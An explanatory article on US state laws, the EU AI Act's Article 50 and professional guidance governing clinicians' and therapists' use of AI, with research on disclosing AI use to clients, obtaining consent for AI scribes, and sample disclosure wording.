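An Illinois law that took effect on August 1, 2025, restricts how therapists may use AI and requires disclosure and consent in only one situation. It covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed therapists, but not psychiatrists, because they are physicians.

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* allows therapists to use AI only for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. Supplementary support includes preparing therapy notes, analysing anonymised data and finding referrals. Neither may involve therapeutic communication, which the law defines broadly to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

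Hope's condolence message would be hard to defend under this law because it expressed sympathy rather than dealing with an appointment. Declan's therapist would also struggle to defend using ChatGPT to decide how to respond to a client during a session. He might cite another provision, which bars AI from generating therapeutic recommendations "without review and approval by the licensed professional" and so seems to allow them with review. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and regulators or courts may have to decide which uses they permit.

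In Illinois, a therapist who uses AI to record or transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, and can withdraw that agreement later. Accepting general terms that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count. If Molly Quinn's therapist had worked in Illinois, she could not lawfully have started recording while Quinn was still thinking about it.

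The consent rule doesn't cover notes made without a recording. A therapist could type up what she remembers of a session, have AI turn it into a progress note and not tell the client, as long as she followed the confidentiality rules. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

### State laws passed in 2026

Several states have since copied parts of the Illinois law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Maine and Colorado limit therapists to administrative and supplementary uses of AI and require consent before AI records or transcribes a session. Maine's law took effect in July and Colorado's in August. A therapist in Maine must also explain how the tool will store session data, whether it will be used to train AI, and what happens to it when therapy ends.

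Vermont relies on professional review instead. Its June 2026 law lets mental health professionals use HIPAA-compliant AI tools within their scope of practice if they review and approve the services.

Rhode Island's rule covers all health care, but only when providers use AI for documentation. Providers who document visits with AI must notify patients and check the notes for accuracy afterwards. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) reproduces the full provision, which sets no penalty and doesn't say whether the notice has to come before the visit. Louisiana has also required notice of AI recording or documentation since August.

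Arizona's new rule could apply more broadly than any of these. Silverboard and colleagues report that, from January 1, 2027, behavioral health professionals in the state must obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI. That wording isn't limited to recordings, so it might cover a therapist who uses AI to plan a session or write to a client.

California's legislature passed a similar therapy bill almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026. The bill's final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have required therapists to get consent to record sessions with AI, and clients who refused would have kept their rights to care. California therapists must still follow the state's general law on recording conversations.

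### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required transparency about some AI systems since August 2, 2026. Companies whose systems interact directly with people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marking rule doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

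A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus, kept these duties but delayed the marking rule until December 2, 2026, for companies whose systems were on the market before August 2.

Professionals who use AI have fewer duties under the article. They must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. They must also tell people when they use a system to infer those people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. For example, a therapist would have to tell a client if software judged the client's mood from their voice.

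The professional's duties under Article 50 don't appear to cover a private letter that a doctor drafts with AI and personally sends to a patient. The patient is corresponding with the doctor, not with the AI, and the letter isn't published to inform the public. The company that made the software may have to put a hidden mark in the text, but the patient won't see it. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

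### The professions' own guidance

Professional bodies tend to recommend more openness than the law demands, but mostly can't punish members for ignoring the advice.

The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology advises psychologists to explain an AI tool's purpose, benefits, and risks, and to obtain informed consent. The guidance is separate from the association's enforceable ethics code.

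The American Medical Association's principles, adopted in 2023, call for disclosure when AI directly affects care, medical decisions, communications or the medical record. They make no exception for text a physician has reviewed. The principles are association policy and don't bind individual doctors.

In Britain, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, relies mainly on its general standards, which require doctors to communicate honestly, not mislead patients, and give them the information they need to make decisions about their care. The council can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, but its standards don't make clear whether an unlabelled AI draft is misleading.

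American medical boards could adopt a stricter rule. Their national federation recommended in 2024 that states require doctors to "maintain transparency about the use of AI in healthcare". The Medical Board of California wrote in its August 2026 *Legislative Analysis* that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require specific notices to patients about AI.

### One test-result message under each rule

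AI drafts a message telling the woman with the slightly abnormal thyroid result that she needs no treatment. Her doctor reads the message, approves it and sends it under the doctor's name.

| Rule | Who is bound | Must the doctor mention AI? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices | No, because she reviewed the message | $25,000 per violation for a licensed facility |
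| Utah | Licensed occupations under the Department of Commerce | Probably not, because the patient isn't interacting with AI | $2,500 per violation |
| Texas, HB 149 | Health care providers | Disputed; if so, one notice at the start of treatment may be enough | $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | Yes, if the AI suggested that she needs no treatment | $25,000, or $250,000 if for financial gain |
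| Illinois | Therapists other than physicians | No, because she is a physician | $10,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island, documentation law | Health care providers and facilities | No, because the message doesn't document a visit | None in the provision |
| EU, Article 50 | AI companies and, for some uses, professionals | No | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| American Medical Association | No one; the principles are advisory | Yes | None |
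| American Psychological Association | No one; the guidance is for psychologists | Not applicable, but a psychologist would be advised to | None |
| General Medical Council | Doctors in the UK | Unclear | Loss of the right to practise |

Under SB 1188, whether the doctor has to tell the patient about the AI depends on what it did, even if the patient receives the same message. If the AI read the patient's result and chart and recommended no treatment, the doctor used it for a clinical recommendation and has to tell the patient. If the doctor reached that conclusion herself and asked the AI only to phrase it kindly, SB 1188 probably doesn't apply.

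If no one had read the draft, California would require a disclaimer at the top and instructions for reaching a person. Utah's law might also apply if the AI was answering the patient's questions by itself.

### Does the human-review exemption reward real checking?

The exemption in California's AB 3030 gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read AI drafts, because unread drafts must be labelled and patients tend to think slightly less of labelled messages. If AB 3030 required the label on every AI message, it would give clinics no reason to check them, although the threat of malpractice claims still would. The exemption also limits the label to messages that no clinician has read, so patients are less likely to get used to it and ignore it.

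This defence works best if the law's main purpose is to prevent errors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) begins with the danger of hallucination, where AI invents facts, and a competent reader can catch such errors.

However, the exemption requires only that a review took place, regardless of its quality. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require clinics to keep a record of the review. A doctor who spends three minutes comparing the draft with the patient's chart gets the same exemption as one who glances at it for five seconds. The doctors who missed most of the errors in the portal-draft simulation would all have had a good claim to the exemption. The label's effect on satisfaction may even encourage doctors to approve drafts with little or no review, since a quick click is the easiest way to avoid the label.

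Assembly member Mia Bonta raised a similar problem while supporting another California bill, AB 1979. She cited a 2023 study in which a biased AI model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 percent, and argued that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that providers can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. A doctor can be free to use their own judgment and still not use it on a particular message, and the law adds no duty to tell the patient about the AI.

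Patients also can't tell whether an unlabelled message is their doctor's own writing or an AI draft that she reviewed and approved, because the final version of AB 3030 lets both go unlabelled. The bill's author, Lisa Calderon, was concerned that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". In the California Hospital Association's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), the state's hospital and medical associations acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages came from their providers.

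The exemption probably gets clinicians to open more drafts than a universal label would, but the law does little to make them check carefully. Regulators could look in hospitals' audit logs for signs that drafts were approved without a real review. The reviewed-by-a-human label in the 2024 analysis would preserve some of the incentive to check, because a clinic couldn't honestly put it on a message that nobody had read. It would also tell the patient that AI was involved, but she would still have to trust that the review was careful.

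## How should professionals tell clients and ask for consent?

A short notice at the start of the relationship is enough for routine uses of AI, but a professional should ask permission before software records a client or helps decide what to say to her. Most laws leave the wording to the professional. Few researchers have tested wording or timing with therapy clients, legal clients or students, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of freelancers' clients, news readers and patients whose doctors use ambient scribes.

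### What freelancers tell their clients

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied people who find work through online freelance platforms. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Finally, they showed clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what the policies allowed.

About 79 percent of the freelancers used AI in their work. Of the 41 interviewees, 16 told clients only if asked, nine told clients but stressed that AI had only a supporting role, eight decided case by case, five disclosed it proactively, and three would not tell clients at all.

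Most of those who kept quiet did so because they found the subject unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to telling a boss which software they use for email. Many also assumed that clients already knew, and 63.5 percent thought clients could recognise AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. One, who also worked as an instructor, could spot AI in students' work and took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". But clients rated their confidence in spotting AI at only 3.11 out of 5.

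In the surveys, 25.9 percent of clients expected freelancers to tell them about AI use without being asked, while only 8.6 percent of freelancers said they would. Hwang and colleagues conclude that clients prefer proactive disclosure, but that overstates the result, since more clients (40.7 percent) thought disclosure was unnecessary. Among freelancers, 53.8 percent thought it was unnecessary.

Freelancers and clients also disagreed about which uses were minor. Both considered proofreading and summarising minor. Freelancers also counted drafting emails, but clients considered this major if the email went to a customer or employer. All the clients treated generating ideas as major, while many freelancers saw early brainstorming as minor. A client who allows "minor" use may therefore be agreeing to much less than the freelancer thinks.

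Written policies only partly solved the problem. Freelancers tended to read strict policies too loosely and permissive ones too strictly. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers who used it anyway to say so, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to stay silent, because telling the client would confirm the misconduct.

These percentages probably don't apply to licensed professions. Freelancers' clients are buying a product, can set their own AI policy, and may be able to get a refund. A company that gives its law firm written guidelines is in a similar position. But a patient or pupil usually has less power than the professional and has often confided far more. In *I Don’t Trust AI*, a set of interviews with college-aged counselling clients, participants consistently wanted informed consent for any use of AI in their counselling, and one said she would stop going to a counsellor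 who used it. Students also want their teachers to disclose AI use, according to research by Luo cited in Glessmer (2025).

The freelancers' mistaken belief that clients can tell when they use AI probably carries over to therapy, because people reading therapists' messages do little better than chance at telling whether AI wrote them. The disagreement about email probably carries over too, since a therapist may think of a reply to a grieving client as correspondence while the client thinks of it as part of her therapy.

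### Six ways to tell a client

| Form | What the client learns | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice on a website or door | The practice uses AI somewhere | Almost nothing | She doesn't read it, or can't tell whether it applies to her |
| Clause at the start of the relationship | Which kinds of AI the professional uses, and for what | A few minutes, once | She signs without reading, or the tools change later |
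| Label on each message | AI helped with this message | Little effort, but some loss of trust | It comes too late to refuse, and she ignores labels if they are on everything |
| Spoken request before recording | Software is about to record her, and she can ask questions | Several minutes with a new client | She agrees out of politeness, or the professional can't answer her questions |
| Written consent | Details of storage, access and risks that she can keep | Time to prepare, read and file the form | It becomes one more form to sign |
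| Right to refuse | She can have the service without AI | The professional must be able to work without it | She doesn't know about it, or fears worse service |

Some doctors rely on notices because they don't think using an AI scribe requires consent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63 percent of the 141 British general practitioners who used a scribe said they routinely asked for consent. One pointed to notices on doors and desks. Another had never asked permission to dictate referral letters and saw no difference, although a dictation machine records only the doctor. The share was lower in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, where only two of eight psychiatric clinicians said they had asked permission to record.

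Asking for consent aloud takes time. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 17 family doctors around Toronto. One doctor needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the AI scribe to a new patient, and could not confidently answer patients' questions about where the data went.

Patients may also feel unable to refuse. A physician quoted in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A form avoids the face-to-face request, but the palliative care team in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* chose spoken consent because written forms were difficult for patients with limited function.

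A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that patients are comfortable. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused a scribe after a sign or a spoken explanation. But Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe they could have declined, and 18.9 percent did not want their provider to use it again. The survey's response rate is unknown and most respondents were 70 or older, but the gap suggests that some patients accept a recording they would rather not have.

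Patients can also change their minds about consent during a visit. One of the Toronto doctors described a patient who agreed to the scribe and later asked to have it turned off. Another patient refused to be recorded even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him.

### Wording and timing

Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients about requests to use an ambient scribe. When the request briefly described the tool, 81.6 percent agreed, but only 55.3 percent agreed when it also covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. About a third of the agreement therefore depended on omitting those details. The survey doesn't show which detail made people less willing, and patients might answer differently in an exam room. But 59.2 percent did not want their data shared with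 the tool's vendor, and a brief request can easily leave out that the data will be shared.

The scripts that clinicians receive often leave out the use of AI. Abridge's website suggests that doctors tell patients about "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note", according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. With this script, doctors ask for permission without mentioning AI or an outside company. Baum (2026), in *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, gives a script that mentions AI and offers patients the choice to turn it off and have notes taken by hand. But the script also includes the false claim that the AI "only records medical details we discuss". An ambient scribe records the whole conversation, and some of the Toronto doctors found patients' casual remarks about relatives in their notes.

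A disclosure on a written message can explain what the human did. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) reports that readers take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that no person was involved, and that showing the human contribution can prevent this. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people who were cautiously willing to disclose AI use generally preferred to describe how they had used it, often because they feared losing credit for their own work.

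Describing the human's part in the work doesn't reliably restore trust, though. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* that participants considered it important to disclose AI use, but trusted a sender less even when he had used it only to help "refine and present" his thoughts. The best reason to describe the human's work is that it makes the disclosure more accurate.

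More detailed disclosures can lower trust further. In an experiment with 40 news readers, Puttur Venkatraj, Kusters and colleagues (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), detailed disclosures in news make readers check sources more but trust the news less, although readers say they prefer the detail. A client who asks more questions after a full explanation may be using the information well, even if her trust has fallen.

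The reason given for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said the purpose was to protect privacy rather than to cut costs. A doctor might similarly get a better response by saying that an AI scribe lets her look at the patient than by saying it saves her time, but she should give the real reason.

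Patients' favourite wording isn't necessarily the clearest. The Duke team wrote its five sample notices partly to make patients feel comfortable, and the most popular one mentioned only "automated tools", a term that could also include a spellchecker.

Many patients want to hear about an AI scribe before they arrive for a visit. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,893 patients at UC Davis Health before the health system introduced a scribe. Asked when they would best like to learn about it, 43 percent chose when they made the appointment, 15 percent on arriving at the clinic, and 32 percent on reaching the exam room. Most (57 percent) wanted to be told in person, and 45 percent chose email. Only about a fifth of the invited patients responded, and they were older and more often white than the clinics' other patients.

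Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit and confirming their consent just before recording, with both steps kept separate from the general treatment forms. This gives patients time to think and lets them refuse without doing so face to face. It would have suited Molly Quinn, who asked her therapist for time to research the note-taking tool.

### Three disclosures for one therapist

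Suppose a therapist uses AI to write scheduling emails and wants to start using it for session notes and for suggesting questions during sessions. She could put the first disclosure in her welcome letter:

> I use AI software to write emails about appointment times and bills. The company that runs it has a contract to protect your details. I write all my other messages to you myself. I can write the appointment and billing emails myself too, if you'd prefer.

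For session notes, she could send the details when the client books, then ask aloud before she starts recording:

> I'd like to record today's session so that AI software can draft my notes. The recording goes to an outside company, which deletes it within a week and doesn't use it to train AI. The software makes mistakes, so I check every note. You can say no, or tell me to stop at any time, and I'll write the notes by hand. May I record?

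She should raise AI-suggested questions at least one session before she wants to use them:

> I'm thinking of using AI software that listens while we talk and suggests questions on my screen. I'd decide what to ask, but some questions would come from the software. It could be wrong, or distract me from you. An outside company would receive everything we say. We can also carry on as we are, and I'll be just as happy to work with you. I'll ask you next week, so you have time to think it over.

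The promises about contracts, deletion and training have to be true of the products she uses.

The scheduling emails need the least explanation because the client only needs the time and the bill to be right. The emails still reveal that she is in therapy, so the software has to be secure. A reply about the death of the client's dog goes beyond scheduling, and the therapist promises in the first disclosure to write it herself.

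Professionals need a client's permission to record because recording sends her own words outside the room and the resulting note stays in her file. She has to know beforehand so she can decide what to say. In the NYU survey, 35 percent of patients said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health if an AI scribe was recording. A signed form gives the client a copy of the details, and some states require written consent.

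The suggested questions need the fullest discussion because they affect the therapy itself. Among the NYU patients, 63.1 percent were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7 percent with AI helping to plan treatment, and 30.1 percent with AI helping with diagnosis. Agreeing to AI notes therefore doesn't mean agreeing to AI questions. The therapist should also ask again if the conversation becomes more sensitive. In *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies*, a focus-group study of tools that analyse therapy clients, eight clinicians stressed that consent may change with the content of the session. Some states may not allow this use of AI even with consent.

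Hwang and colleagues propose a similar "disclosure ladder", which runs from no disclosure for minor uses to approval in advance for fully automated work. They suggest the requirements could depend on what share of the work AI produced. Using the share makes sense for a freelancer's report but not for therapy, where one AI-suggested question out of 40 could change the direction of a session.

### What should happen after a client finds out?

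One freelancer told Hwang and colleagues that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". A freelancer who isn't forgiven can look for another contract, but when a therapist isn't forgiven, the client who leaves has to tell her story again to a stranger. Researchers have mostly measured how much trust falls when people discover AI use, and have done less work on how to repair it. The known cases suggest that an apology may not be enough. Quinn, for example, left her therapist even though the therapist offered to stop using the tool.

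The professional should begin by answering the client's questions honestly and completely. That means saying which messages or notes involved AI, what client information went into the tool, which company received it, and whether the company still has it. If Clarke's therapist had kept the chatbot history, she could have shown Clarke what she told the chatbot and what it wrote.

The professional should then stop using AI with that client unless she agrees to it, and correct any errors in her record. It would also be fair not to charge for a session spent discussing the problem, though Declan's therapist did. If the client wants to leave, the professional should help her find someone else. An apology doesn't replace a breach notice if the professional put protected health information into a consumer chatbot. The professional should write the apology without AI, since an Alabama judge suspected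 that Hall had used AI to write his.

A professional who has been using AI without telling clients can admit it before any of them notice, which damages trust less than being exposed. If one client finds out, the professional should also tell any others whose messages or records they used AI on in the same way.

### What can employers and software makers do?

Employers can approve a few secure tools and give examples of what staff may use them for. Hwang and colleagues found that vague instructions, such as to use AI "with common sense," gave freelancers little help. They also recommend safe harbours, which protect people from punishment if they honestly report their AI use.

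A clinic can ask patients whether they consent to an AI scribe when they book and record their answers, so that those who refuse don't have to repeat themselves to each doctor. It can also train staff to answer questions about data storage. Scribe vendors largely leave the consent process to hospitals, according to Lawrence and colleagues. EMARKETER suggests that vendors state how long they keep conversations and regularly remind clinicians to get consent.

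Software makers could also prevent a scribe from recording until the doctor has entered the patient's answer. The software should never add a statement of consent to the notes by itself, which Saucedo alleges Abridge's software did.

If patient portals labeled AI-drafted messages by default, doctors wouldn't have to decide each time whether to mention AI. The labels wouldn't prevent the loss of trust that comes with disclosure. Schilke and Reimann found in *The transparency dilemma* that trust falls whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. A clinic could label only medical advice and personal messages, not appointment reminders, so that patients don't start ignoring the labels.

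The software can compare the draft with the final message, so it could accurately label each message as edited by the doctor or sent unchanged. Few doctors would want a patient to see that they had sent a draft unchanged, so the labels might encourage them to read drafts more carefully, though some would probably just change a word or two.

Patients could also choose whether to be told about AI use. Cavalier and colleagues consider this ethically reasonable but difficult in practice. A portal could store the choice with a patient's other preferences, but patients would first need to know that their doctors might use AI to write to them.
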